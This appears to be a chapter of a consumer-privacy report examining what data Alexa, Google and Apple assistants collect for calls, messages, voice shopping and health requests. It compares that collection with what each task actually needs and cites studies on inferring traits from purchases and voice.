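Unlike a weather forecast, a phone call uses data about another person as well as the household. When someone says "Alexa, call Grandma", Amazon has to match that name to her number. Zhang and colleagues found that their participants were more sensitive about communications than about data on how devices operate.

### From a name to a number

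Users must register for Alexa Communication, Amazon's calling and messaging service, before making their first call. During registration, the Alexa app asks to import the phone's contacts. If the user agrees, Amazon copies the list and updates it whenever the user opens the app, so it also collects contacts saved after registration.

Alexa then looks for "Grandma" among those contacts. Amazon also has to work out whether she uses Alexa Communication, because that determines where the call goes. If she does, the call rings on all her supported Echo devices and in her Alexa app. If she doesn't, Alexa calls the phone number in the contact list, and her phone shows the mobile number the household registered, unless someone has turned off caller ID. A household can call up to 100 numbers this way in the United States, Canada, Mexico and the United Kingdom.

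Checking which phone numbers have accounts can expose a service's users. WhatsApp runs this check to show people which of their contacts they can message. The University of Vienna reported that researchers used the same mechanism to check more than 100 million numbers an hour and found 3.5 billion accounts. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, has since addressed the problem. Any company that matches numbers on a server has to limit how many someone can look up, though the WhatsApp finding isn't evidence that Amazon's service has the same weakness.

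### What the record of a call reveals

A call produces both content, meaning what people say, and facts about the call, such as who called whom, when and for how long. Amazon says it does not store calls or information about their content. That statement doesn't cover the facts about the call, and Amazon clearly keeps some of them, because the Alexa app lists calls from up to the last 90 days. Amazon's *Calling and Drop In History* explains how to remove one entry or all of them from this list, but not whether Amazon also deletes its own record.

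The list also omits group calls and calls made through skills or a linked mobile account. An empty list therefore doesn't mean that nobody has a record of a call. For an ordinary phone call, the telephone company usually has one too.

These facts alone can reveal a lot. A single call to a gambling helpline may reveal more than an hour of recorded small talk. Or suppose the household calls the grandmother every Sunday, then starts calling every day, and one afternoon calls a hospital and an aunt within the same hour. Anyone who saw the list of calls could guess that the grandmother was ill.

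The contact list makes the guessing easier because a label like "Grandma" or "Dr. Lee, cardiology" shows the relationship immediately, while a bare number reveals little until someone looks it up. Names and times are also easier for a computer to search than audio.

### When Alexa encrypts a call end to end

By default, Amazon encrypts calls between Alexa devices end to end, so it cannot listen to them, but some features suspend this protection.

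| Type of call | What happens to the audio |
|---|---|
| Between Echo devices or Alexa apps, with default settings | Amazon encrypts it end to end |
| With Enhanced Features switched on | Amazon decrypts it on its servers, processes it and encrypts it again |
| With Call Captioning switched on | Amazon does the same, to turn the speech into text |
| To a landline or mobile number | The part that travels over the telephone network has no encryption |

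According to Amazon's *Turn Alexa Communication Enhanced Features On or Off*, Enhanced Features include group calls, reactions, visual effects and group Drop In, which connects several devices at once. The setting appears to affect ordinary calls too, because Amazon writes that "your audio and video calls" will be decrypted when it is on, without limiting this to group calls. A household that turned it on for one family group call may therefore lose end-to-end encryption on its ordinary calls until someone turns it off.

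Alexa can caption calls, which can be essential for a person who is hard of hearing, and it can also translate the captions, according to Amazon's *Use Call Captioning and Call Translation on Your Alexa Calls*. To show the user what the other person is saying, Amazon has to process that person's speech. Amazon doesn't mention notifying them in its FAQs or its captioning instructions.

Encrypting a call doesn't cover the command that starts it. Amazon receives "Alexa, call Grandma" as a voice recording, like any other request. If the grandmother has only a landline, no setting can make the call end-to-end encrypted.

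### Messages, notifications and email

Alexa messages have less protection than Alexa calls. Amazon's servers convert voice messages to text and text messages to voice, so Amazon has to process their content. Users can remove a conversation from their own list but not from the other person's. Deleting voice recordings and transcripts doesn't necessarily delete messages, since Amazon may keep the messages so it can continue to show them.

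The Alexa app can also read a phone's notifications aloud on some devices, such as earbuds. Amazon stores the notifications on its servers "for a limited time" so that the user can ask to hear them again, but doesn't say how long. To limit interruptions, the user can choose which apps and contacts to hear from with a feature called VIP Filter. Amazon stores those names too, which gives it a short list of the people the user most wants to hear from.

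Amazon collects more when a user links an email account to Alexa+, which can then draft and send messages on request. Amazon stores content from the user's emails, including contacts and upcoming events, and uses it to provide, improve and personalize its services. Sending an email requires the recipient's address and the text, but not the date of a dinner invitation that somebody else sent last week. That date would be useful, though, if the user later asked Alexa what was happening on Friday.

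### Drop In and the "recently active" indicator

Drop In, an optional Alexa feature, connects a call without anyone having to answer. The receiving Echo plays a tone and shows a light, and the caller can hear the room. If both sides have screens, the caller first sees a blurred picture that soon clears.

Someone in the household has to give each contact permission, but that permission also covers the other people in the contact's household, so allowing an aunt may also allow her teenage son. Guests and flatmates have no say unless they know about the feature, and they may first learn of it when they hear the tone.

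People with this permission can see whether someone is near the household's device without dropping in, because their Alexa app or Echo screen shows a "recently active" indicator. Amazon bases the indicator on interactions with Alexa and, on the Echo Show, on motion sensors. Someone who checked it several times a day could work out when people get up, go out and come home.

A family might use Drop In's activity indicator to see that a grandmother has been in her kitchen this morning rather than wake her with a call, but a controlling partner could use it to keep watch on someone. The household can turn off Drop In for a contact or a whole device, and should check the list of permissions after a breakup or when a flatmate moves out.

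### People who never agreed

The Alexa app needs only the phone owner's permission to access contacts, which may include the names and numbers of several hundred other people. Most of those people will never know that Amazon has their details, so they can't correct or delete them. Amazon can even have the details of someone who has deliberately avoided Alexa, if relatives who use it have shared their contacts.

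Sharing a contact list puts some of the people on it at greater risk than others. A woman who has moved to escape a violent ex-husband may give her new number to only three friends, and one of them may import it to a smart speaker. A therapist's number in a client's contacts can reveal a relationship that both expect to stay private.

People who send messages to a user have a similar problem. Amazon converts the grandmother's voice message to text on its servers and records a friend's invitation as an event. In the European part of its privacy notice for Gemini apps, Google acknowledges that when it summarizes an email from a named contact, it processes personal data about others that the user has given it.

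Asking everyone in an address book for consent would be impractical, and the requests would be a nuisance. But companies can notify people when it matters. Amazon already texts anyone a user names as an emergency contact. Amazon could also avoid much of the problem by importing fewer contacts.

### Whether the provider needs the whole list

Companies have a reasonable case for collecting contacts, because an assistant can't match a name to a number without a list. Google's *Manage contact info from your devices* explains that when a user says "Hey Google, call Sam", the data helps to select the right contact. Google also saves whether the user contacts someone often, which could help it choose between two Sams. Automatic updates are also useful, since a call based on an outdated list might reach a stranger.

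The assistant therefore needs a contact list, but it may not need a copy of the whole list on a server, because a phone already has its own list and could do the matching itself. Google has separate settings for sharing contacts with apps on an Android phone and with devices such as a smart speaker, so a user can allow the first without the second.

An app can carry out a Siri request without seeing the user's contacts. If someone asks Siri to send a payment to "my mother" through an app without access to contacts, the app receives only those two words, according to Apple's *SiriKit security for iOS, iPadOS, and watchOS*. If the app has access, it receives the mother's details. When a message mentions "my brother", Siri leaves the phrase as it is, whether or not the app has access.

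An Apple device may send contacts' names and relationships to Apple, partly to help Siri recognize speech. Unusual names are hard to transcribe if they aren't already in the system. Even though Apple's identifiers change, a set of family names and relationships could identify some users.

A kitchen speaker is a harder case because it has no address book. It could rely on a nearby phone, as the HomePod mini 2 does for Siri AI requests involving messages. But then a child at home couldn't call the grandmother while the parent who owns the phone was at work. A contact list on a server solves this problem. Amazon lets users add contacts by hand, so the household can turn off the import and enter only the grandmother's number. Importing the full address book saves typing and suits people who call many different numbers, but this household doesn't need it to call her.

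### Calls and messages with Google and Apple

Google also offers household contacts for its speakers and displays, a short list of people whom anyone at home can call. The feature is available in English in the United States. However, anyone who can use the display can see the contacts' phone numbers, and Google saves the calls to the activity record of the person who set up the list.

To call other contacts by name, the user must turn on personal results and Web & App Activity, a setting that saves activity across Google's services, although a call doesn't inherently require that record. Everyone in the home can use the owner's contacts unless someone sets up Voice Match, Google's version of voice ID. Google says it records the command to make a call but not the conversation.

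Gemini uses more data on phones, where Google's mobile apps process call and message logs as well as contacts to choose the right person to call or message and the most helpful app. When someone switches from Google Assistant to Gemini, Google may also import up to 90 days of their earlier requests, such as "Send a message to Sasha". On some Pixel phones, Gemini can make the call itself, for example to book a restaurant table, after asking the user to confirm what it will share.

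Dictating a message can weaken the privacy of an encrypted messaging app. WhatsApp encrypts messages between the sender's phone and the recipient's, but a message that someone composes with Gemini goes to Google first. Google states that it does not encrypt such messages end to end. EFF, a digital rights group, found that when a user dictated a WhatsApp message to Siri, the text and the recipient's number went to Apple. In 2025, Magid found that dictated messages went to Apple servers outside Private Cloud Compute, even when the task didn't require it. Apple replied that this was expected for apps that connect to Siri in this way.

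Both findings predate Siri AI. Ahmed (2026), in *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?*, reports that the new version often shows which sources it is searching, such as messages or emails. Researchers would need to repeat Magid's test to find out whether Private Cloud Compute now protects dictated messages.

Siri reads incoming messages aloud without sending their contents to Apple. Gemini can't read notifications by default, but a user can allow it to. EFF could not find any explanation from Google of what it then collects or stores.

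### The household's calling row

The household's corrected list has five types of data for the call to the grandmother.

| Data type | What the call requires | What Amazon may hold | How the household can limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | The grandmother's name and number | Every contact in the phone | Turn off contact import, which deletes the imported contacts, and add her by hand |
| Content | Sound passing between the two ends | Nothing after the call, according to Amazon | Leave captions and Enhanced Features off when nobody needs them |
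| Voice | The spoken command, until Alexa places the call | The recording and transcript of the command | Delete them, or set automatic deletion |
| Account information | A calling service; Amazon requires registration | The account and the registered mobile number | Turn off caller ID, which hides the number from the grandmother but not from Amazon |
| History | None | A list of calls and Drop Ins | Remove entries from the app, though Amazon may keep its own record |

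If the grandmother got an Echo, Amazon would encrypt the household's calls to it end to end by default. She would also need to register for Alexa Communication, and Amazon would then hold data about her as a customer as well as a contact.

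## Shopping: payment details, addresses and purchase history

A voice order relies mostly on data that Amazon already holds. Someone in the household says a few words, and Amazon takes the address, the payment method and often the choice of product from the household's account.

### From "reorder paper towels" to the front door

When a customer says "Alexa, reorder paper towels," Alexa searches their past orders for the right product and adds it to their Amazon cart, according to the product review site Reviewed. The customer doesn't have to name a brand or pack size because the past order already includes both.

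Alexa then prompts the person speaking to place the order. According to Amazon's *Place Orders with Alexa*, Alexa uses the account's default shipping address and payment method, except for some purchases that customers have to complete in the app or on the website. This avoids reading out a card number in front of guests, but it also lets someone order without giving any information that only the account holder knows.

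If a household has never bought batteries from Amazon, Alexa has no earlier order to copy and will probably suggest a product marked "Amazon's Choice". Alexa therefore needs some purchase history to reorder a product, but not to order it for the first time.

Amazon may give a customer's name and address to an outside carrier that delivers their package, according to Amazon's *Additional State-Specific Privacy Disclosures* (2025). A customer who uses Amazon Key for garage deliveries also shares the garage's location with the delivery company. The driver needs this information to deliver the package.

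The order appears in the customer's order history on the website and in the Alexa app. Medicine orders have their own page at Amazon Pharmacy. Deleting the voice recording and transcript doesn't delete the order. Amazon may also keep a record of products the customer searched for, so it could have a record that someone asked about pregnancy tests even if they didn't buy one.

Amazon keeps customers' transaction history to let them review and repeat purchases and to improve its recommendations. It sets no fixed retention period, and a customer might want to reorder the same product for decades. The history also includes the addresses customers have sent orders to. Sending a birthday present to a grandmother would leave her address in the household's account, even if nobody had imported a contact list.

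Customers can ask Amazon to close their account and delete its data. Amazon received about 14.9 million such requests in 2024 and processed about 5.6 million. In the other cases, the customer canceled or didn't complete verification. The figures don't separate customers who changed their minds from those who gave up.

### Buying from an outside seller

Some skills, such as a restaurant's skill for ordering dinner, sell things directly. With the customer's permission, the skill can use a payment method stored with Amazon. The seller may then receive the customer's name, email address, shipping and billing addresses, phone numbers and the last four digits of the payment method. According to Amazon's *Shopper FAQ* for Amazon Pay, only the payment processor, the company that handles the transaction for the seller, receives the full card or bank account number.

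A restaurant needs a name, an address and probably a phone number to deliver dinner. A billing address is harder to justify, although sellers may use it for invoices or fraud checks. A skill that sells extra trivia questions doesn't need a shipping address.

Developers of other skills collect payment details directly from customers, and the household's voice purchasing settings may not apply to those skills. Someone who has turned off voice purchasing at Amazon could still have a skill that accepts spoken orders.

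### Who can place an order

Amazon turns on voice purchasing by default. A household can require a spoken code, accept orders only from recognized voices, or turn the feature off.

Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa* explains how to set a four-digit code that the speaker must say aloud before Alexa places an order. The code can prevent accidental orders and orders by a toddler who doesn't know it. But a flatmate who overhears the code can use it to place another order, a risk that customers at a shop's card reader can reduce by covering the keypad.

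Limiting orders to recognized voices avoids this problem, but it requires a voice ID, so the household has to give Amazon a model of someone's voice to protect a card. The restriction doesn't cover digital purchases, such as Kindle books, or Amazon Pay transactions, according to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*. Amazon also deletes voice IDs when a customer chooses not to save recordings, so the household can't combine the restriction with the strictest recording setting.

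A household that turns off voice purchasing needs neither a code nor a voice model. People can still say "Add batteries to my shopping list" and buy them later on the website. This is probably the best option for people who order by voice only occasionally, but it would be a real loss for someone who has difficulty using a screen.

Children's purchases have separate rules. A parent must give permission before anyone can use a kid skill, one its developer has identified as meant for children under 13. By default, a parent must also approve each voice purchase made from Amazon through a kid skill, such as extra stories. Parents can remove this approval step or block purchases in kid skills entirely. Amazon turns off voice purchasing in Amazon Kids on Alexa, its separate experience for children.

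These protections depend on which skill or mode a child is using. A seven-year-old who orders a toy through ordinary Alexa is using the household's general settings, which allow voice purchases by default. Amazon will refund accidental Alexa purchases of digital content if the customer asks within seven days.

### What purchases reveal

A few years of orders can reveal far more about a person than a single order for paper towels. In *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*, Berke, Larson and colleagues (2025) tested how well purchases predict personal characteristics. They used about 1.8 million purchases by 4,248 US customers, who had shared their histories and answered a survey about themselves.

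The researchers sorted the purchases into 1,619 product categories. They used fairly simple statistical models, which were given only whether each customer had bought something in each category, not how many times. They trained a separate model for each characteristic on 80% of the customers and tested it on the rest.

They evaluated the models by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. An AUC of 0.9 means that, given one person with a characteristic and one without it, the model gives the person with it the higher score 90% of the time.

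| Characteristic | AUC |
|---|---|
| Female | 0.91 |
| Aged 55 or older | 0.87 |
| Black | 0.81 |
| Regular cigarette use in the household | 0.73 |
| Regular alcohol use in the household | 0.63 |
| Diabetes in the household | 0.61 |

Diabetes was hard to predict partly because the survey asked about everyone who lived in the household or shared the account. When the researchers included only people who lived alone and didn't share an account, the AUC rose to 0.82. The paper's summary gives this higher figure, but the lower one is more relevant to a family with one Amazon account, because a shared purchase history reveals less about each person.

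Buying a container for used needles multiplied the model's estimated odds of diabetes by more than seven, and buying rolling paper multiplied the odds of marijuana use by more than 30. Other clues were much less obvious. Buying pickles, for example, made the model more likely to classify a customer as white and less likely to classify them as Black.

Someone worried about revealing a particular health condition could buy the most revealing products in a physical shop instead of online. This would do little to hide their gender, which the researchers could predict with an AUC above 0.8 from a random 15% of the categories.

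The participants had all agreed to share their data and had each bought at least 50 different products, so they may not represent all customers. Even a model with an AUC of 0.82 would make many false guesses about a condition that most people don't have. But Amazon has far more data than the researchers did, including exact products and quantities, so it could probably make better predictions.

Berke and colleagues didn't test whether purchases reveal income, household size or a new baby, but some of these can be inferred with little statistical work. Regular orders of newborn diapers are an obvious clue to a new baby, and customers can tell Amazon directly by creating a baby registry. Amazon lists baby registries among the information that may reveal protected characteristics such as age or gender.

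### Assistants that compare products and buy elsewhere

In May 2026, Amazon combined Alexa+ with Rufus, its shopping chatbot, to create Alexa for Shopping. US customers can use it in the Amazon app and on the website without owning an Echo. Constantin (2026) reports in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* that it had more than 400 million users in a year, a figure that presumably includes Rufus users.

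Amazon now uses conversations with an Echo to recommend products, and draws on shopping activity for Alexa's answers elsewhere. In one of Amazon's examples, a parent discusses a science fair project with the Echo, and the next day the app suggests supplies for a homemade volcano. In another, a customer's dishwasher breaks down, and Alexa already has the make of the machine on record because the customer once asked Alexa+ about detergent. These features are useful, but someone talking about homework in the kitchen may not realize they are adding to a shopping profile.

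The assistant can store details about family members, pets, interests and dietary needs. Customers can also upload photos, and a photo taken to ask how to remove a stain from a rug may show much of the living room. Amazon's *About Alexa for Shopping* advises customers not to share sensitive personal data with Alexa if they don't want Amazon to use it. Customers may be able to leave such data out of a conversation, but a person with diabetes who orders needle containers can't hide the order from the company that fills it.

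Alexa for Shopping can also act later without a new request. It can add paper towels to a customer's cart every month, leaving the customer to review the cart and pay. It can also buy a product with the customer's default payment method when the price drops to a target the customer has set. In another of Amazon's examples, the assistant adds a sunscreen to the cart if the price drops to $10 and the customer hasn't bought it in the last two months, which requires the assistant to check past purchases.

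Since May 2026, a page called About You has shown Amazon customers some of what the company has concluded about them. The page draws on purchases, searches, saved lists, product reviews and conversations with Alexa for Shopping. *Amazon has an uncomfortably personal profile on you* (Arntz, 2026) describes a shopper who read in her profile that she "has flat buttocks" and thought this might have come from leggings she had bought.

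Arntz, writing for the security company Malwarebytes, points out that a purchase or search may be for someone else. Customers can remove individual entries, but Arntz found no way to stop Amazon from making such inferences. The page is still an improvement, because people need to see their profile before they can correct it.

Amazon's assistant can buy from other companies' websites through a feature called Buy for Me. The customer confirms the address and payment method on Amazon, which then completes the purchase at the other shop. Amazon says that the shop receives the customer's name and address, and that Amazon can't see any other orders the customer has placed there.

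When Amazon's AI tool buys from another shop for a customer, the shop can learn less about that customer. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) describes a stationery seller who received orders from anonymous email addresses ending in "buyforme.amazon". She didn't sell on Amazon and hadn't known it was listing her products. EcommerceBytes, a news site for online sellers, reports that these orders don't appear in the customer's account with the brand. But Amazon gets a record of a purchase it wouldn't have seen if the customer had bought directly from the shop.

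If a customer uses another company's shopping agent, that company may learn what they considered buying as well as what they bought. Constantin reports that Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's agent, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, doesn't think outside agents are very good or more convenient. Blocking outside agents keeps more shopping conversations away from other companies but leaves more of them with Amazon.

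### What voice adds to an order

Most of the data in a spoken order would also exist if the customer had typed the order. The table compares three ways to buy the same batteries from Amazon.

| | Speaking to an Echo | Speaking in the Amazon app | Typing on the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, address and payment | Amazon records the order | Amazon records the order | Amazon records the order |
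| Audio | Amazon saves the recording unless the customer chooses otherwise | Amazon deletes the recording after processing | None |
| Words | Transcript | Transcript | Typed search |
| Who can start an order | Anyone the Echo can hear, by default | Anyone who can use the signed-in phone | Anyone who can use the signed-in account |

Voice shopping mainly adds a recording, which may include other people in the room, and the possibility that one of them will place an order. Amazon's *About Voice Shopping* shows that Amazon can handle a spoken shopping request without keeping the audio. Saving an Echo recording may help with voice ID or later improvements, but it isn't needed for the order.

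The website can collect more about what a customer considered than Alexa can from a request like "reorder paper towels," which involves no browsing. Someone who compares eight brands of batteries online may leave a record of all eight in their browsing history, which Alexa for Shopping can later use to find deals.

Buy with Prime lets people use their Amazon account on other shops' websites. Amazon gives those shops the customer's name, email address, delivery address, phone number and the last four digits of the payment method. It gives similar data to sellers that use Alexa skills.

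### The household's shopping row

The household's corrected list has five types of data for an order but leaves out purchase history, which Alexa uses to choose the product for a reorder. Adding purchase history brings the household's map to 30 function-data pairs.

| Data type | What the order requires | What Amazon may hold | How the household can limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account information | A way to identify and contact the buyer; Amazon requires an account | Name, email address and phone number | Check which skills have permission to receive them |
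| Location | A delivery address | Every address to which the household has sent an order | Order on the website and, where possible, collect from an Amazon Locker |
| Payment information | One valid payment method | All the payment methods saved in the account | Turn off voice purchasing, which limits who can use them but doesn't delete them |
| Preference | None, if the speaker names the product | Stated and inferred details in About You | Remove entries |
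| Voice | The spoken order, until Alexa places it | The recording and transcript | Delete them, or type the order |
| History | The earlier order, for a reorder; none for a first purchase | Past orders and product searches | Buy sensitive products elsewhere; deleting recordings doesn't remove orders |

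## Health advice and emergency help: health information

When someone in the household asks Alexa how to sleep better, they tell Amazon something about their health, even if they never mention an illness. The other four requests can also reveal health information, though less directly, such as when someone orders medicine or calls a clinic.

### How an assistant learns about someone's health

Assistants get health data in four ways. People ask about symptoms. They link a medical record or a wearable device, such as a watch that measures heart rate. They order medicines or set reminders to take them. A company may also infer something about a person's health from their voice, coughing at night, or a change in routine, such as lights that often come on at three in the morning.

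The labels in the inventory by Zhang and colleagues can understate how much health data is involved. The inventory lists "health information" for only two of its six health functions, health advice and heart rate monitoring. For sleep monitoring, it lists account information, daily routine, location and preference instead, although a record of someone's sleep is about their health. It doesn't list health information for nutrition planning either, but a useful diet for someone with kidney disease has to take the disease into account.

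### Asking for advice

Alexa needs very little data to give general sleep advice, such as keeping a regular bedtime and drinking less coffee, and can do so without identifying the speaker. But Amazon still links the question to the household's account.

Alexa+ users can easily share more health information, such as by sending a photo of a blood test to ask what the results mean, or by asking Alexa to remember a child's peanut allergy. Other people in the home may be able to retrieve such notes, which would help a babysitter check the allergy but could also expose a flatmate's note about antidepressants.

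Amazon's separate assistant, Health AI, began in the app of One Medical, the chain of clinics Amazon owns. Amazon opened it to all US customers on its website and shopping app in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Amazon's Health AI is now open to all US customers* (2026). Health AI can answer general questions without seeing the user's medical records. Healthcare Dive reports that if someone asks about a new supplement, it can check their prescriptions, recent lab tests and health conditions, and refers complex interactions to a clinician.

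Health records are useful for the supplement question because a person who lists their medicines from memory may forget the one that matters, but they aren't needed for a question about treating a minor burn. In Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website, expands free virtual care*, Andrew Diamond, One Medical's chief medical officer, said that many people can get what they need from Health AI without consulting a doctor, especially if they share their records. He also hoped the assistant would introduce more people to One Medical, so the company has a commercial interest in people using it.

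Giving a chatbot access to years of health records won't necessarily lead to better decisions. ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026) describes an Oxford study in which chatbots identified nearly 95% of conditions when researchers gave them clinical cases, but ordinary people using chatbots reached the right answer less than 35% of the time. The chatbots evidently had enough medical knowledge, and much of the difficulty lay in their conversations with users.

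### What Apple and Google offer

In November 2026, Apple presented a redesigned Health app, built around Siri AI, that adapts to the user's health metrics, according to MobileSyrup's *Apple redesigns Health app with Siri AI at its core* (2026). Apple had tested the app in beta software but removed it in October, telling MacRumors that it would launch later in the year. On recent Apple Watches, Siri can already answer some questions about the wearer's health data, such as how long they slept, without sending the request to a server.

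Apple is testing fuller health advice in a separate research app. The Apple Health AI Usage Study, which opened in mid-November, aims to recruit up to 200,000 iPhone users in the United States and run for more than a year. Participants ask health questions and get answers based on medical journals. Apple produces these answers with OpenEvidence, a company whose AI tool doctors use. Participants can also choose to share their resting heart rate, activity, sleep and lab results.

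Apple says that it anonymizes the data before sending it to an outside cloud provider and that nobody uses it to train AI models. OpenEvidence deletes each question and answer within 24 hours, according to Technopolis News' *Apple partners with OpenEvidence to study AI health answers* (2026). That is much shorter than Amazon's or Google's default for ordinary requests, but it applies to OpenEvidence's copy, and the study presumably can't produce findings unless some data is kept longer. Apple has not said whether the research will lead to similar answers in Siri.

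Google began testing a Gemini-based health coach in its Fitbit app in October 2025. The coach uses data from wearable devices to give advice on exercise and sleep. To win approval for its purchase of Fitbit, Google promised the European Commission in 2020 that for at least ten years it would not use European users' Fitbit health data for its advertising. That promise doesn't cover a question about insomnia put to a Google speaker, which Google handles under the household's ordinary activity settings.

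### Medicines and reminders

A reminder to take a medicine can reveal a diagnosis. "Take metformin at eight" suggests diabetes, and "take lithium" suggests bipolar disorder. Alexa may also announce the reminder aloud when guests can hear it. Deleting the voice recording doesn't delete the reminder, because Amazon keeps the details so that Alexa can still deliver it.

A medication reminder needs the time and wording the person will recognize. For someone who takes only one kind of tablet in the morning, "Take the morning tablets" works as well as the drug's name. A person with five different medicines may need the names to avoid a dangerous mistake, so the extra detail is easy to justify.

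Ordering the medicine requires more information, because a pharmacy has to know the drug, the patient and usually the prescription. A household that buys a sleep remedy from Amazon therefore creates a kind of health record in its order history. The research on purchases showed that some products strongly suggest a particular condition.

### Calling for help

Emergency Assist is an Alexa subscription that lets someone say "Alexa, call for help" and speak to a trained agent. The agent can request fire, medical or police services. Anyone in the household can make the call, so a visiting grandchild could get help for a grandmother who had fallen.

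The subscriber can save allergy details for first responders to see. Amazon classifies these details as health data. If the caller uses the Alexa app and has turned on location sharing, Alexa also sends the phone's last known location to the agent and the emergency contacts. Amazon notifies those contacts when a call begins and when it ends.

Most of this is easy to justify. An ambulance crew needs to know where to go, and a paramedic who is about to give penicillin needs to know about an allergy. The notifications can be dangerous, though, if the subscriber's emergency contact is a violent partner. A woman who calls for help from the app while hiding from him could alert him to the call and show him where she is, unless she had already changed the contact.

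Amazon may record calls to the helpline. Subscribers can review and delete Emergency Assist audio or have Amazon delete it after 3 or 18 months, but Amazon doesn't make clear whether this includes the call recordings. Deleting the audio does not delete the subscriber's preferences and device settings.

The service does not replace 911, the US emergency number, and may fail during a power or internet outage. The caller also has to describe the emergency before the agent can request help, so someone who loses their speech in a stroke may not be able to use it.

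### What voice offers older and disabled people

For someone with poor eyesight, a tremor or difficulty standing up, a spoken request may be the only practical way to get help quickly. The same person may also depend on Alexa for everyday tasks. Amazon suggests using an Echo to manage appointments, set reminders and follow exercise routines, which are harder to do on a phone for someone who can't read the screen.

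The need for emergency help changes how much data collection is reasonable to accept. An 82-year-old who lives alone may gladly let Amazon store her allergy details if the alternative is lying on the kitchen floor until a neighbor visits. Muting the microphone or unplugging the speaker is far riskier for her than for a healthy person who carries a phone. She still has an interest in who hears the recordings, and her relatives shouldn't assume that because she needs emergency help, she agrees to let them monitor her all day.

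*More Americans Are Using AI for Health Questions* (2026), from AARP, the US organization for people aged 50 and over, reports that more older people are asking chatbots for medical information. It cites experts who warn of another risk, that chatbots can miss emergencies. Older people may benefit more from a quick way to reach a person than from a more personalized answer.

### Coughing and snoring

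An Echo can detect coughing or snoring and start a routine in response, such as playing white noise. It listens for these sounds only during hours the user has chosen, and Amazon says the audio stays off its servers.

However, a record that a sound occurred is separate from the audio itself. A short text entry such as "Someone snored at 2:14" holds the information that matters for health. Google can receive such events from its Nest Hub. Amazon's assurance covers only the audio, and it is unclear whether the company keeps a record of routines triggered by snoring.

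The device may also attribute the sound to the wrong person. In a shared bedroom, it can't easily distinguish one partner's cough from the other's, and someone who later reads the record can't easily tell who coughed either.

### Estimating illness or mood from speech

Researchers have also tried to detect far subtler signs of illness in people's voices. In *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool to Detect Signals Consistent With Moderate to Severe Depression*, Mazur and colleagues (2025) tested software from Kintsugi, a company that developed voice analysis for mental health. They collected speech from 14,898 adults in the United States and Canada who each spoke for at least 25 seconds and completed a standard depression questionnaire. They trained the software on speech from about 70% of the participants and tested it on the rest.

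The software flagged 71% of the people whose questionnaire indicated moderate or severe depression, and did not flag 74% of the others. Suppose 10 people in a group of 100 are depressed. At these rates, the software would flag about 7 of them, along with about 23 people who aren't depressed. This could be useful to a clinic that follows up with an interview, but a company that assumed everyone flagged was depressed would be wrong about three times out of four.

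Good results can also be misleading. During the pandemic, several teams reported that software could detect COVID-19 from audio recordings. Coppock and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening over simple symptoms checkers*, using recordings from 67,842 people in Britain, 23,514 of whom had tested positive. At first, their models reached an AUC of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. When they compared infected and uninfected people of similar age, gender and symptoms, the figure dropped to 0.62. The models had mostly learned to recognize differences between the groups that weren't caused by the virus.

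*Contactless cardiac arrest detection using smart devices* (Chan and colleagues, 2019) describes software trained on recordings of emergency calls to recognize the gasping that often follows cardiac arrest. The software detected 97% of the gasping segments in those recordings. When tested for false alarms on 164 hours of sleep sounds from 35 bedrooms, it wrongly flagged up to 0.22% of the short segments, or about three an hour. Requiring a second gasp soon after the first removed nearly all of these false alarms. Nobody had a cardiac arrest in the bedrooms, so the study doesn't show how many real ones the software would catch at home.

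All of this is harder in a kitchen, where a command like "Alexa, turn off the lamp" lasts two seconds instead of 25 and there may be noise from a dishwasher. But an Echo picks up the same people for years, which could make a change in someone's voice easier to notice than in a single recording. Longer conversations with Alexa+ also provide more speech.

In 2018, Amazon obtained a US patent on estimating a speaker's physical and emotional state from their voice. In the patent's example, the assistant detects a user's cough and offers a recipe for chicken soup, then cough drops. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention but doesn't require the owner to build it, so this one doesn't show that an assistant company diagnoses its users.

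Amazon did sell one product that estimated mood, the Halo wristband, released in 2020. Its optional Tone feature rated how positive and energetic the wearer sounded. Amazon said that the wearer's phone analyzed the speech and then deleted it. The company discontinued Halo in 2023. Tone is evidence that Amazon could estimate mood from speech and was willing to offer this to customers who chose it, but not that Alexa does it now.

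### Why US medical privacy law often doesn't apply

The main U.S. federal law on medical privacy, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers health insurers, most doctors, hospitals and pharmacies, and the contractors that handle patient data for them. Whether it applies depends on who holds the information, not what the information is about, though many Americans assume that the law protects all their medical information.

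HIPAA restricts how a doctor can use and share a record of a patient's insomnia, but it generally doesn't apply when the patient tells an ordinary voice assistant about it, because the company providing the assistant isn't treating them or working for someone who is. In 2019, Amazon began letting some healthcare companies offer Alexa skills that met HIPAA's requirements, but it ended support for these third-party skills in 2022.

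HIPAA covers Amazon's patient records at One Medical and Amazon Pharmacy, but not a casual health question to the kitchen Echo, even if the same person uses all three. If a patient has a hospital send their record to an app they chose, HIPAA usually doesn't protect the app's copy.

Companies' references to HIPAA can therefore mislead. Apple says its Research app stores shared data in a system designed to meet the law's "technical safeguard requirements". This security promise is valuable, but it doesn't mean that HIPAA's limits on using and disclosing patient data apply to Apple.

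An FTC rule requires many health apps not covered by HIPAA to notify users after a breach, which can include the company sharing users' data without their permission. The rule doesn't limit what the apps collect.

### Washington State's law

Washington's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in March 2024, goes much further. It protects information that a company can link to a person and that identifies their past, present or future health. This explicitly includes inferences from other data, so a retailer creates health data if it uses a customer's ordinary purchases to infer that she is pregnant. The question about sleeping better would probably count too, because the law covers services that help people learn about or improve their health.

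Under the act, a company needs consent to collect this data unless the data is necessary for a product or service the person requested. It needs separate consent to share the data for other purposes and a signed authorization to sell it. The company must also publish a separate health data policy. Amazon's is called the Consumer Health Data Privacy Disclosure.

The right to delete is unusually strong because a company that receives a deletion request must pass it on to the outside companies it shared the data with, and they must delete their copies too. This helps Alexa users because deleting something at Amazon doesn't normally remove what a skill's developer holds.

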